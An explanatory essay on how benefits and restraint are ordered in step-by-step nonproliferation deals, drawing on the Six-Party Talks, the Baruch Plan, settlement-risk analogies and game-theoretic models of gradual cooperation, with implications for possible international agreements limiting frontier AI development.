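# The order of benefits and restraint in step-by-step nonproliferation deals, and what it implies for AI bargains

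## What do the two sides exchange, and why does the order matter?

In a nonproliferation deal, one state limits or gives up a nuclear weapons programme in return for something from other states, such as fuel, money, an end to sanctions or a promise not to attack. Governments have made such deals with North Korea, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. Each time, they had to agree on what each side would deliver and when.

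The order matters because nobody can force a state to deliver its half of a bargain. A customer can sue a builder who takes the deposit and disappears, but a government that shuts down a reactor in exchange for oil has no court that can make the other side ship it. Whoever acts first therefore depends on the other side choosing to perform after it has received the first side's half. The other side may well do so, because it may want the next instalment or worry about what a cheated partner would do, but the first mover is relying on those motives and has no way to enforce the agreement.

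### What each side gives

The provider is the state or group that supplies the benefits, and the recipient is the state that receives them and limits its nuclear programme in return. An inducement is a benefit offered in exchange for restraint. Lifting a penalty counts as an inducement, and the right to sell its oil again can be worth more to a country under sanctions than any aid. Restraint is any step the recipient takes to limit or reverse its programme, from pausing a reactor to scrapping it or shipping bomb material abroad. Verification means establishing that the restraint has happened. This is usually done by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body that checks nuclear sites and materials.

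The *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005) is a compact example of such an exchange. China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas agreed on it in Beijing on 19 September. North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and to returning to IAEA inspection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. The other five said they were willing to supply energy, and South Korea repeated an earlier offer of 2 million kilowatts of electric power. The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea. The United States and Japan each agreed to take steps towards normal relations with North Korea.

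These goods arrive in different ways. Electricity is supplied month by month, and the supplier can cut it off. A promise not to invade takes a moment to make but must be kept for decades, so a recipient that disarms in exchange for one always, in a sense, goes first.

### Four possible orders

A deal can be back-loaded, with most of the benefits coming after most of the restraint. The recipient dismantles its programme, inspectors confirm it, and the provider then provides the benefits. This order carries little risk for the provider but a great deal for the recipient, which has to give up the programme that prompted the offer before it gets most of what it was promised.

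Putting benefits first shifts the risk to the provider. In a front-loaded deal, the provider delivers most of the benefits before the recipient carries out most of the restraint, and by then the recipient may no longer see a reason to dismantle anything.

Under an alternating arrangement, usually called action for action, the two sides take steps in pairs, one step each. The provider might ship one tranche (instalment) of the benefit, and the recipient might seal one building. If the steps are small, a side that cheats gains only a little. But the process is slow and creates many occasions for a quarrel, and one side still has to move first in each pair.

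In escrow, the provider gives the benefit to a third party, such as a bank or another government, which releases it only after a trigger, a verified event that both sides agreed on in advance. The recipient can see that the provider no longer holds the money, and the provider knows that the recipient cannot use it yet. A third party can also hold a sensitive asset of the recipient's, such as enriched uranium. Both sides depend on the third party and on whoever certifies that the trigger has occurred.

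Real agreements mix these orders. A deal might open with a modest advance, alternate steps for a year and keep the largest benefit for the end. A party's exposure at any moment is what it would have lost if the other side stopped performing and kept what it had received. Choosing an order largely means choosing whose exposure is larger and for how long.

### Why each side wants the other to go first

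In June 2018 Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged a promise of security guarantees for a promise of denuclearisation, with no timetable for either. A month later, in The Diplomat's *North Korea Talks*, Joshua Nezam described what each side risked by moving early. If Washington relaxed sanctions at the start, Kim would have less reason to finish disarming, and normal relations with a North Korea that still had its weapons would amount to accepting it as a nuclear power. If Kim disarmed early, he would give up the weapons that protected him from enemies abroad and perhaps at home. In return he would get a promise from a government that can change course every four years and had just withdrawn from its nuclear agreement with Iran. Nezam also pointed to Libya and Ukraine, which disarmed and later came under attack.

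Self-interest does not explain every such dispute. Nezam recalls that two allies, South Korean president Roh Moo-hyun and American president George W. Bush, fell out over the same point in the 2000s. Roh thought reconciliation had to come before North Korea would disarm, while Bush would consider peace talks only as a possible result of disarmament. Both were on the side offering benefits, but they disagreed about what makes a hostile state give up a weapon.

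The Six-Party Talks began in 2003 in this kind of standoff. Snyder (2007) recounts in *Six-Party Talks* that the United States and North Korea each required the other to meet its demands before it would act. When they finally made concrete offers in June 2004, Washington proposed "comprehensive dismantlement" and Pyongyang proposed a "reward for freeze", under which North Korea would have been rewarded for stopping its program, before dismantling it. A year without talks followed.

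### "Commitment for commitment, action for action"

The fifth point of the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* offered a solution on paper. The six governments agreed to carry out the rest of the statement "in a phased manner", on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". Snyder takes this to mean that both sides would have to prove their good faith by taking concrete steps at the same time, and adds that this was close to the tit-for-tat approach North Korea had long favoured.

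The parties had now agreed to match each other's steps. Washington could not consistently keep demanding complete disarmament before giving any benefit, and Pyongyang could not ask for the whole package in advance. But they had not agreed which steps would be exchanged for which, such as whether sealing a reactor was worth a tanker of oil or an embassy. The State Department was open about this, and in a press release reproduced by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2005), it gave early November as the target for discussing the sequence of events.

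The dispute began before November. North Korea wanted a light-water reactor, a kind of power reactor less suited to making bomb material than the one it already had. The parties had agreed only to discuss the subject "at an appropriate time", a phrase that did not rule out either side's position. According to Snyder, North Korea insisted on having the reactor before it rejoined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the United States held that even discussion of the reactor had to wait until North Korea had rejoined.

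The parties had also not defined what counted as an action. Days before the statement, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of helping North Korea launder money, and the authorities there froze the bank's assets. North Korea treated the release of its funds as a step the Americans owed it, but the Americans called it a legal matter, separate from the bargain.

The two sides must also settle who moves first within each pair of steps. They can act simultaneously when both steps take an instant, like exchanging signatures, but that is not much help when one side has to shut down a reactor and the other has to build one, which takes years. Even a bank transfer must go out either before or after inspectors confirm the step it pays for. In early 2007 the United States broke one deadlock by agreeing, in Snyder's words, to "go first" on the frozen money. This departed from matching steps,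 and Snyder thought it perhaps the most surprising part of that year's agreement.

### The same dispute in 1946

Negotiators faced this problem at the start of the nuclear age. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping the new technology peaceful. Its founding resolution called for work by "separate stages", each of which would build the confidence needed for the next. The negotiators all accepted the idea of stages but fought over what the early ones should include.

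In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech given on 14 June, the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and license and inspect the rest. Once that system was in "effective operation", with punishments for violators in place, bomb-making would stop, the United States would dispose of the bombs it had, and the authority would receive the full know-how. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His draft convention, which he quoted again at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required its parties to destroy all stocks within three months of its entry into force. The system of control would be set up afterwards.

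The United States was both offering a benefit (its knowledge and the end of its monopoly) and giving up weapons, so the labels "provider" and "recipient" do not fit neatly here. The problem of order is the same.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces how the Americans arrived at their position. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, argued that the country had sent its armies home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its troops, so a change made in one step would leave Moscow stronger. Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee preparing the policy, saw the first stage as a test. If it revealed bad faith, there would be no second stage. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, was concerned about exposure and wanted the stages spelled out to show "where the American people would come out if someone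 suddenly doublecrossed them".

The committee's technical advisers disliked writing stages into the plan because doing so implied distrust of the Russians, but they gave way. The resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) provided for the United States to disclose what it knew "by progressive stages". According to Wu's summary, it also reassured American readers that the United States would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway, because all the operating plants would be on American soil during the transition.

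The Soviet Union objected to the same sequence that reassured the Americans. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be a survey of the world's uranium, which meant foreign geologists on Soviet territory, and nothing in the plan obliged the Americans to stop making bombs at that point or by any stated date. Soviet delegates asked what assurance they had that the bombs would ever be destroyed. Wu finds that the Americans never offered more than a pledge to destroy the stockpile once effective safeguards existed. Gromyko complained to the UN Security Council in 1948 that Baruch had a detailed programme for inspecting sources of raw material but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. The commission's majority also wanted the commission itself to decide when each stage was complete. Ten of its twelve members had voted for a report based largely on the American proposals,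 with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, so Moscow cannot have seen the commission as a neutral judge.

The Soviet order had an equally plain defect. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, quite possibly before anyone could check whether another country was building some. Gromyko replied that one could raise the possibility of cheating against any treaty. That was true, but few treaties require one party to give up its most important weapon at the outset. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

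Baruch saw that enforcement would ease the problem, and he proposed penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. This would have provided something like the missing court. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. The United States was in a weak position to complain. As Wu points out, it had strongly supported the veto when the powers drafted the UN Charter, because it was unwilling to let others order its forces into action.

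In a letter to Truman, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Commerce Secretary Wallace (1946) called for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" and described this as the most important single question. But a better sequence probably would not have produced a treaty. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, told Washington that June in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that he believed the Soviet proposal served to obscure the real issue, inspection. A cable of November 1946 complicates that view a little. In it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given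 it up. American officials gave no thought to concessions on the overall plan, including its staged transition, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. A demand that the other side go first can reflect a real fear of being cheated, or it can be a respectable way of refusing. In 1946 it was probably some of each, and neither government could easily tell which it was facing.

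### Why the question now arises for AI

Under some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence, states would forgo or limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, in return for benefits such as access to other countries' models or a share of the income from them. These benefits, too, must come before the restraint, after it, in alternation with it or through a third party. No court would compel either side to keep its commitments. A state that stops first may fall behind in a fast-moving field and never receive the promised access, while a provider that opens its best systems first may help the recipient catch up.

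## How does the order of steps divide the risk of being cheated?

Suppose the provider gives up 60 units of value to supply benefits worth 100 to the recipient, and the recipient gives up 50 through restraint worth 120 to the provider. The units measure whatever each side cares about, including security and money. If both sides do their part, the provider gains 60 overall and the recipient gains 50, whatever the order. If one side stops partway, the order determines who loses and how much.

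### Exposure in one exchange and in ten small ones

If the provider delivers all the benefits first and the recipient then does nothing, the provider loses 60, which is its exposure. If the recipient completes its restraint first and the provider then does nothing, the recipient's exposure is 50. Whoever moves second has an exposure of zero.

The measure includes what the cheated party gave up but not the gain it hoped for. A provider that gives up 60 and gets nothing also misses out on restraint worth 120 to it, but it wouldn't have had that restraint without a deal either.

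Now suppose the two sides divide the deal into ten equal pairs of steps, and the provider moves first in each. The provider gives up 6 with each payment, and the recipient gives up 5 with each answering step. The provider makes each new payment only after the recipient has answered the last one. If the recipient takes a payment and then stops, the provider loses 6, a tenth of what it would have lost by delivering everything at once. The recipient never has anything at risk, because it only answers steps that the provider has already taken.

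The two sides can also take turns being exposed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments* (2021) models two people who trade digital currencies in small packets. One trader sends a single packet. The other sends two, one to match the first and one to move ahead, and they continue in twos until a final single packet completes the trade. In the invented deal, the provider would pay 6, the recipient would respond with two steps that cost it 10 in total, and the provider would then pay 12. Whoever has just acted is one step ahead until the last move, so the provider is exposed by 6 and the recipient by 5, in turn.

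Small steps may also give a merely selfish partner a reason to continue, but not a malicious one, who in the same model never completes the exchange. Small steps also make the trade take longer. *XChange* (2020), a design for trading digital assets without a trusted intermediary, notes this about its own part-payments. The delay hardly matters when a payment takes minutes, but a ten-stage disarmament deal can easily outlast the governments that signed it.

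The figure of 6 also assumes that a tenth of the restraint gives the provider a tenth of the value, which is often false. Suppose the recipient has ten bombs and hands over one at each step. After nine steps it is still a nuclear power, while the provider has paid 54 and may have gained very little. If the recipient then takes the tenth payment and keeps the tenth bomb, the provider is not much better off than if it had paid everything in advance. The recipient has the same problem when its reward is something such as a power station, which is useless until it is finished.

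### How long does exposure last?

Banks run the same risk when they exchange currencies. On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed a bank called Herstatt at half past three in the afternoon. Its trading partners had already paid it German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. As the BIS's *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026) recounts, Herstatt's agent in New York then stopped all its outgoing dollar payments, which left those partners exposed for the full value of the marks. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is an institution that serves central banks.)

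The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, has since defined this exposure in *Supervisory guidance for managing risks associated with the settlement of foreign exchange transactions* (2013). The exposure begins when a bank can no longer be certain of cancelling its own payment, which may be a day or more before the payment is due. It ends when the bank has confirmed that the other currency has arrived, and until then the bank should assume that the currency has not arrived.

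The same rule works for a nuclear deal. A provider's exposure begins when it can no longer call back the fuel or the money, and ends when inspectors confirm the matching restraint. If the recipient only pretends to act, the provider may go on paying. The time between a violation and the moment the other side can establish it is the detection lag. In the invented deal, if the provider discovers the cheating only after three further payments, it has lost 6 × (1 + 3) = 24. The general form is:

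exposure = cost per step × (1 + number of payments made before detection)

The 1 stands for the payment that the recipient failed to answer.

Under the formula, smaller steps stop helping after a point. Suppose the ten payments go out monthly and detection takes three months. If the provider splits the same money into twenty fortnightly payments of 3, six more will go out before it discovers the cheating, and it loses 3 × (1 + 6) = 21. With a hundred tiny payments it loses 18.6. The loss can never fall below 18, the amount the provider pays out in three months, unless inspection is faster or payments are slower.

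Nuclear inspectors have a target for how quickly they should detect diverted material, but it is designed to raise the alarm before a bomb exists, not to limit a provider's losses. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes guidance that detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components, assuming it had already prepared everything else. The guidance allows longer times where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A provider that pays every week could lose a good deal of money before cheating is detected, even if inspectors meet this target.

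Even when monitoring raises an alarm, it may not show whether anyone cheated. *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner 1999), a study of why states so seldom offer each other inducements, describes one such case. In August 1997, instruments picked up unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea, and the United States accused Russia of testing a nuclear weapon. It held to the charge for several months, until outside experts examined the data and found that a nuclear blast could not have caused the readings. Drezner argues that when one side can see only the effects of an action, the other is tempted to cheat and blame something else, and the observer is tempted to allege cheating that did not happen.

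Even when a state is correctly accused of cheating, its benefits may not stop. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) cites the safeguards expert John Carlson's observation that a state thinking of cheating will consider whether others will detect the violation, formally find it in breach, and then act. Each stage can take months. Negotiators can shorten the process by choosing steps that leave little to argue about, at least at first. 38 North's *How to Structure Sanctions Relief in Any Future DPRK Deal* (2018) recommends first steps that are "achievable, concrete, and clear".

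### Which steps can a party take back?

So far the example has treated every step as permanent. If the recipient could restore 80% of what it gave up, it would risk only 10 instead of 50 by completing its restraint first. But the provider would then value that restraint less, because it could be reversed. If its value to the provider also fell by 80%, the provider could be sure of only 24 out of 120, in return for benefits that cost it 60.

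Each side therefore wants to be able to undo its own steps and wants the other's to be permanent. The Strategist's *Reciprocal irreversibility is the key to North Korean denuclearisation* (2019) attributes this to decades of distrust, with each party trying to guard against reversal by the others. Mayhew and colleagues add that fear of cheating may lead states to agree only to basic, reversible measures. They consider this a poor solution because a shallower agreement is harder to verify and easier to violate.

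They also estimate how much time various disarmament steps would add to rearmament, which they define as building ten or more weapons. Disposing of weapons-usable material would add at least two to five years. Destroying all the plants that make such material, including civilian ones, would add five to ten. These figures are for countries with established arsenals and do not apply directly to a state with one reactor and a few kilograms of plutonium. The added time also protects the other side only if it detects the rebuilding early enough to respond.

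No step is completely irreversible, because a determined state can rebuild what it once built. The IAEA uses a more practical test. It can stop monitoring nuclear material that has been consumed, is too diluted for nuclear use, or has become "practicably irrecoverable".

The table sorts common steps in nonproliferation deals by how readily the party that took them can undo them.

| Step | Taken by | How readily that party can undo it |
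|---|---|---|
| Supplying fuel | Provider | Not at all once the recipient has burned it, though the provider can withhold the next shipment |
| Releasing cash | Provider | Not once the recipient has spent it; the provider may be able to freeze what is left in a foreign bank |
| Waiving sanctions (permitting trade while the law stays in place) | Provider | Within days, by withdrawing the waiver or letting it expire |
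| Delisting (taking a company or country off a sanctions list) | Provider | With more difficulty, since it takes a new decision that allies may not support |
| Building a reactor | Provider | It can stop work at any time but cannot recover most of what it has spent |
| Freezing a programme | Recipient | Within days or weeks, if staff and equipment are still in place |
| Disabling a plant by removing or cutting key parts | Recipient | Within months, or perhaps a year |
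| Shipping out or diluting bomb material | Recipient | Over years, if it has to make the material again |
| Destroying equipment | Recipient | Over years, and less if it has civilian plants or hidden spares |
| Giving up knowledge | Recipient | The question barely arises, because scientists keep what they know and can use it to speed up any rebuilding |

The entries for freezing and disabling assume a short pause. A plant left idle for years without maintenance becomes harder to restart, so a freeze can gradually become harder to reverse.

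How hard a step is to undo also does not always match how much it costs. The provider may have spent heavily on a reactor, but the recipient gets no electricity from it until it is finished. A waiver costs the provider almost nothing and may let the recipient sell large quantities of oil until the provider withdraws the waiver.

One way to manage these differences is to exchange like for like. Gary Samore described an example in the Belfer Center's *All in the timing*, written in January 2014, when Iran and six world powers had just settled how to carry out an interim deal. The two sides would take the easily reversible steps at about the same time, with Iran halting some enrichment and the powers suspending some sanctions. They would take the steps that were hard to undo in instalments over six months. Iran would dilute or convert its more highly enriched uranium, and the powers would release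 $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money. Samore argued that either side could then stop at any time and still hold some of its bargaining chips.

### Three ways to cheat

The simplest form of cheating is non-delivery, where one side takes what it was promised and never does its own part. Providers can do this as well as recipients. In 1999, Drezner used the 1994 nuclear deal with North Korea to illustrate the danger of providing benefits first. North Korea had received fuel oil and investment in two civilian reactors, its main concession was still years away, and there were signs that it would renege. The Nautilus Institute's *General Roadmap and Work Plan for Nuclear Diplomacy with North Korea* blames both sides for breaking their commitments but holds that the United States and its allies did so first. People can disagree for decades about who broke the deal first because each side tends to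 describe its own non-delivery as a response to the other's.

A party can also complete a step and later reverse it, and small steps offer much less protection against this. Suppose the two sides complete all ten pairs of the invented deal, the recipient's restraint is permanent, and the benefits are all sanctions waivers. The provider then withdraws the waivers. The recipient was never more than one step ahead of its partner, yet it has lost the whole 50, less whatever it earned while the waivers lasted. The formula for detection lag does not account for this risk, because it applies only when completed steps stay complete.

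The third form is to do exactly what the agreement says in a way that has no practical value. A recipient might demolish a plant it no longer needed. A provider might legalise trade with a country while foreign banks remain too nervous to handle the payments. This is sometimes deliberate, but a party may also have less control over the result than its partner supposed. Drezner cites the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which the United States offered inducements to Iranians who said they had influence over the Lebanese militias holding American hostages. The Americans could not observe whether the Iranians were pressing the militias, so the Iranians could say they had kept their side of the deal even if few hostages came home.

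This kind of cheating can take the longest to detect, because the cheated party may need months to learn that a benefit is worthless, and even then can't point to a broken clause. Paying for something that both sides can see and that is valuable in itself helps. Drezner suggests that this is partly why states often buy votes in international organisations. In 1961 the United States agreed to provide Haiti with $5 million in airport facilities in return for its vote to expel Cuba from the Organization of American States, and there was no doubt how Haiti had voted. In a nuclear deal, shipping a weighed quantity of uranium out of the country is more like a vote than promising to "cooperate with inspectors" is.

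### Costs that exposure leaves out

A party can have a very small exposure and still lose badly when a deal fails. Many currency trades now settle through systems that release each payment only if the other also goes through, so neither side can lose what it paid. The BIS points out that such a system does not by itself remove the cost of replacing a failed trade at the new market price, or the trouble of not having the currency when it was needed. A provider can similarly lose time. It may have lost only 6 in fuel, but if the recipient enriched uranium at a hidden site during two years of talks, the provider must now negotiate over a larger programme.

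The provider may also have less to negotiate with. The calculation counts the benefits as a cost of 60 to the provider but leaves out what the recipient does with them. If the two are rivals, the recipient may spend some of that money on weapons or use it to withstand the next round of sanctions. Drezner gives this as a main reason why governments hesitate to offer inducements to adversaries. In the late 1980s, American policymakers held back large-scale aid to the Soviet Union partly because they feared that an economic recovery there would restart the Cold War. Recipients similarly worry that a concession made today will become leverage against them later. According to Drezner, a recipient is most willing to accept an inducement when it expects frequent conflict with the provider, which is also when the provider is most reluctant to offer one.

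Leaders also have to think about blame at home. Drezner notes that democratic leaders who back down from a commitment can lose public support, legislative support or their office, and argues that this makes their promises more believable. But voters can also punish a leader for trusting the wrong partner. A president who ships oil to a hostile state and gets nothing back may suffer political damage far out of proportion to the value of the oil, and so may refuse a risk that the country could easily bear.

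A failed bargain can damage unrelated ones. After Herstatt closed, other traders began withholding payments until they had confirmed that their partners had paid. With everyone waiting, currency trading came to a halt, and the turmoil subsided only when the major central banks signalled that they would supply enough cash. Governments that see another state cheated may likewise insist on going second, and they have no equivalent of a central bank to reassure them.

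### Is equal exposure fair?

If neither side can avoid exposure, it seems fair that they should carry equal amounts of it. In the invented deal they could come close by taking turns to be one step ahead, with 6 at risk for the provider and then 5 for the recipient. This rule is easy to state, and neither side has to admit to being the weaker one. Mayhew and colleagues expect symmetry to influence how much inspection states will accept, because each state knows it will have to allow at home whatever it demands of the other.

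But the 60 and the 50 measure each side's loss by its own valuation, so a point lost by one side may hurt much more than a point lost by the other. The simplest reason is a difference in wealth. If the provider had total resources of 6,000 and the recipient had only 200, the provider would lose 1% of its resources by losing 60, while the recipient would lose a quarter of its resources by losing 50.

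Differences in security matter more. A rich government can replace lost money in its next budget, but a state that gives up the weapons protecting it may be unable to rebuild them for years, and an enemy could attack in the meantime. The state might never recover, so it can't count on being able to repeat the game next year.

This does not mean the provider should always go first. The provider may be the recipient's neighbour, and if early benefits help the recipient finish a bomb, the provider's wealth will not make it safe again. A rule that favoured the weaker party would also give every recipient a reason to exaggerate its weakness.

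A better test is whether each side could survive the worst loss that the order allows. By that standard, a wealthy provider should usually carry more of the early risk when the benefit is money or fuel and cheating can be detected quickly. A recipient should not have to destroy its main protection in return for a waiver that the provider can cancel within days. A provider should not release a large sum in advance if being cheated would probably leave it with a new nuclear power on its border.

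In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) uses a model to find that states can reassure each other by taking costly steps if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A rich provider that risks a sum it would hardly miss may be sharing the burden sensibly, but it gives the recipient little evidence of its intentions, since a provider that planned to cheat could do the same.

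## When do small reciprocal steps make cheating less attractive?

Dividing a deal into small steps limits what a cheated party can lose. It can also give the other party less reason to cheat, because a party with payments still to come would lose them. The economist Schelling (1980) made this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives the same. Whoever gives first may find that the other then gives nothing, and since both can foresee this, they may never start. If they break the million into a series of small gifts, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money. Schelling adds that dividing the gift makes even the first step safer, because both can see how much a cheat would forfeit.

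Political scientists use the term "shadow of the future" for how much expected future dealings affect a decision made today. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) gives the example of trading thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil. Either side would be less tempted to break the deal if they split it into a series of payments and deliveries. He credits the idea to Schelling and to Robert Axelrod, who argued that answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating makes a party's later benefits depend on how it acts now.

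### What must hold at each step

A selfish party will perform its next step if the future benefits it expects from the relationship are worth at least as much as it would gain by stopping now. In the invented deal, the recipient gives up 50 by restraining itself and values the provider's benefits at 100. If the provider delivers everything up front, the recipient already has the 100 and can keep the 50 by not performing. It will perform only if continued good relations with the provider are worth at least 50 to it.

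In the ten-step version, each payment is worth 10 to the recipient and each answering step costs it 5. If the recipient stops after the first payment, it saves 5 but forfeits nine more pairs of payments and steps, worth a net 45. If it stops after the ninth, it saves 5 and forfeits one pair, worth a net 5. The recipient needs another reason to perform only after the tenth payment, and good relations worth 5 are then enough. With *n* equal steps, good relations must be worth 50/*n*.

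Slow detection raises how much good relations must be worth to deter cheating. If three more payments go out before the provider notices a violation, the recipient can fake steps seven to ten, save 20 and still collect every payment, so good relations would have to be worth 20.

The recipient may also plan to collect the early payments and leave. Suppose it badly needs fuel for one winter, so the first three payments are worth 25 each to it and the other seven are worth 25 altogether. After the third payment, it would lose 5 and gain less than 4 from each further step, so it stops. By then the provider has given up 18 and received two steps of restraint worth 24, so it comes out ahead, provided those steps were valuable in themselves and the recipient cannot undo them. If they were two months of a freeze, the provider has gained very little. It can guard against this by holding back what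 the recipient wants most until later, but then the recipient has to do more of the early work for less.

### The last step

Now suppose the recipient places no value on relations after the deal. It will not reciprocate the tenth payment, and the provider, foreseeing this, will not make it. The ninth payment then becomes the last, so the recipient has no reason to reciprocate that one either. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to each earlier payment, so the deal never starts.

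Without some goodwill, smaller steps don't help, and a deal with a hundred tiny payments unravels in the same way as one with ten. But if the steps are small enough, a little goodwill can sustain a much larger deal. For example, if good relations are worth 3 to the recipient, ten steps fail because skipping the last one saves the recipient 5, while twenty steps succeed because skipping the last one saves only 2.5.

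Oye thinks the problem of a known last move matters less between governments than in a laboratory, where an experimenter can announce that a game will end on the tenth move. Governments seldom know which of their dealings will be the last. This argument is good for trade or military spending but weaker for a disarmament schedule, because the schedule has numbered steps that come to an end and the recipient can demolish a building only once.

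Some restraint does recur, however. A recipient might keep a reactor shut for another year in return for another year's fuel, with no fixed end. Suppose that in each round it gains 10 from the fuel and loses 5 by keeping the reactor shut, and the chance of another round is always *w*. The future rounds are worth 5*w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least the 5 it could save by cheating if *w* is at least one half. *w* must be higher if the recipient is impatient, and Oye notes that leaders in their final term probably discount the future more than those who expect to stay in office.

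The relationship can also become more valuable as the deal goes on. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which countries specialise and invest in serving a particular partner. They cannot recover these investments if they fall out, so cooperation starts slowly and then deepens. A recipient that has rebuilt its export industries while sanctions were suspended may similarly have more to lose at the tenth step than at the first. Oye points out that specialising makes a country's own promise more believable but exposes it to cheating by its partner.

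### Finding out whether a partner is trustworthy

The unravelling argument assumes that each side knows the other is purely selfish, and a little doubt about this can stop the unravelling. If the provider thinks there is at least an even chance that the recipient values good relations enough to answer the final payment with restraint, it will make that payment, since it is risking 6 to get restraint worth 12. Even a purely selfish recipient then has reason to answer the first nine payments, because it gives up 5 each time to get another 10. If it cheats on the tenth, the provider has still gained 48 overall, as long as each tenth of the restraint is worth a tenth of the whole.

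*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) models two partners who are each unsure about the other. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship, starting small, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. A related paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at the outset.

In the invented deal, for example, a provider that delivers everything at once gains 60 if the recipient is honest and loses 60 if it is not, so it needs at least a 50% chance that the recipient is honest to avoid an expected loss. If its first step risks only 6, and a dishonest recipient would cheat at that step, a one-in-eleven chance is enough.

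A dishonest recipient would wait to cheat if the provider planned to deliver all the remaining benefits after a successful trial. It would give up 5 to pass the trial, then collect benefits worth 90. The stakes must therefore grow slowly enough that a cheat would rather take a small gain now than wait for a larger one. In the best arrangements in *Starting Small and Commitment*, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. They do so more slowly in the outcome that Watson selected in 1999 using a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. Governments can always reopen a schedule, so they should probably not expect a few months of compliance to show whether a partner is trustworthy.

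A further difficulty, under Kydd's theory of costly reassurance, is that a step small enough to be safe may also be small enough for a cheat to imitate. To be believed, a government may sometimes have to take a larger step than seems prudent. Kydd discusses the theory in light of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* found that costly signals work in the direction the theory predicts.

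All this assumes the two sides are willing to agree on a schedule. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for when they are not, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* summarises it, one side announces small conciliatory moves in advance and makes them without waiting for an agreement. If the other side reciprocates, the moves get larger. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on this strategy, adds that no move should be so large that the other side cannot reciprocate.

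GRIT starts with a small concession, so a nervous government might try it, but a suspicious opponent might dismiss it for the same reason. It relies on increasingly large later moves to persuade the opponent. Schelling noticed that governments also hesitate to begin because proposing a bargain can make them look too eager for one. He thought a history of successful small bargains would help, because each side could then make proposals and normally expect the other to meet it halfway.

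### When a party cannot take back what it gave

In most repeated exchanges, a party that is cheated can retaliate by going back to its old behaviour. If a country raises tariffs, for example, it can expect its partners to raise theirs. But a country that has destroyed its weapons may be unable to respond this way.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study this problem with two players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period. Each player loses from its own cooperation, gains from the other's, and can never reduce its level. A player can therefore punish cheating only by refusing to cooperate further. The players cannot move to full cooperation at once, because a player that did so would have nothing left to withhold if the other held back.

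The formal condition resembles the one for the invented deal. A player compares skipping today's increase, after which cooperation stays where it is for good, with making the increase and benefiting from all the later ones. In one worked example, full cooperation is 1 and each player values a benefit next period at 80% of the same benefit now. The best path they can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises gradually towards 0.8. More patient players get closer to 1, but a gap remains for any fixed degree of impatience, because near full cooperation one more increase by both players brings almost no joint gain, while each could still gain noticeably by skipping its own.

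That result depends on benefits that level off smoothly. If they instead rise linearly to some level and then stay flat, sufficiently patient players can approach full cooperation, while those below a critical level of patience cannot cooperate at all.

Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. The players in their model avoid the last-step problem because they never reach a last step, which also means they never quite finish. That may be acceptable to two countries that scrap four-fifths of their tanks, but a provider negotiating over nuclear weapons may care mainly about the remaining fifth.

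They also show that sufficiently patient players can do almost as well when they must take turns as when they move at the same time. This suggests that who goes first in each pair of steps matters less than the number and size of the pairs, at least when both sides are patient and have similar stakes.

### What if the valuable part comes in one piece?

Small steps help less when most of the value arrives with the last piece, as with the power station and the tenth bomb. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models partners who take turns contributing to a project and cannot recover their contributions. Some projects go unfinished even though they would be worth more than they cost. The result is efficient if the partners first make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. Escrow can do something similar for a reactor or a large sum of money.

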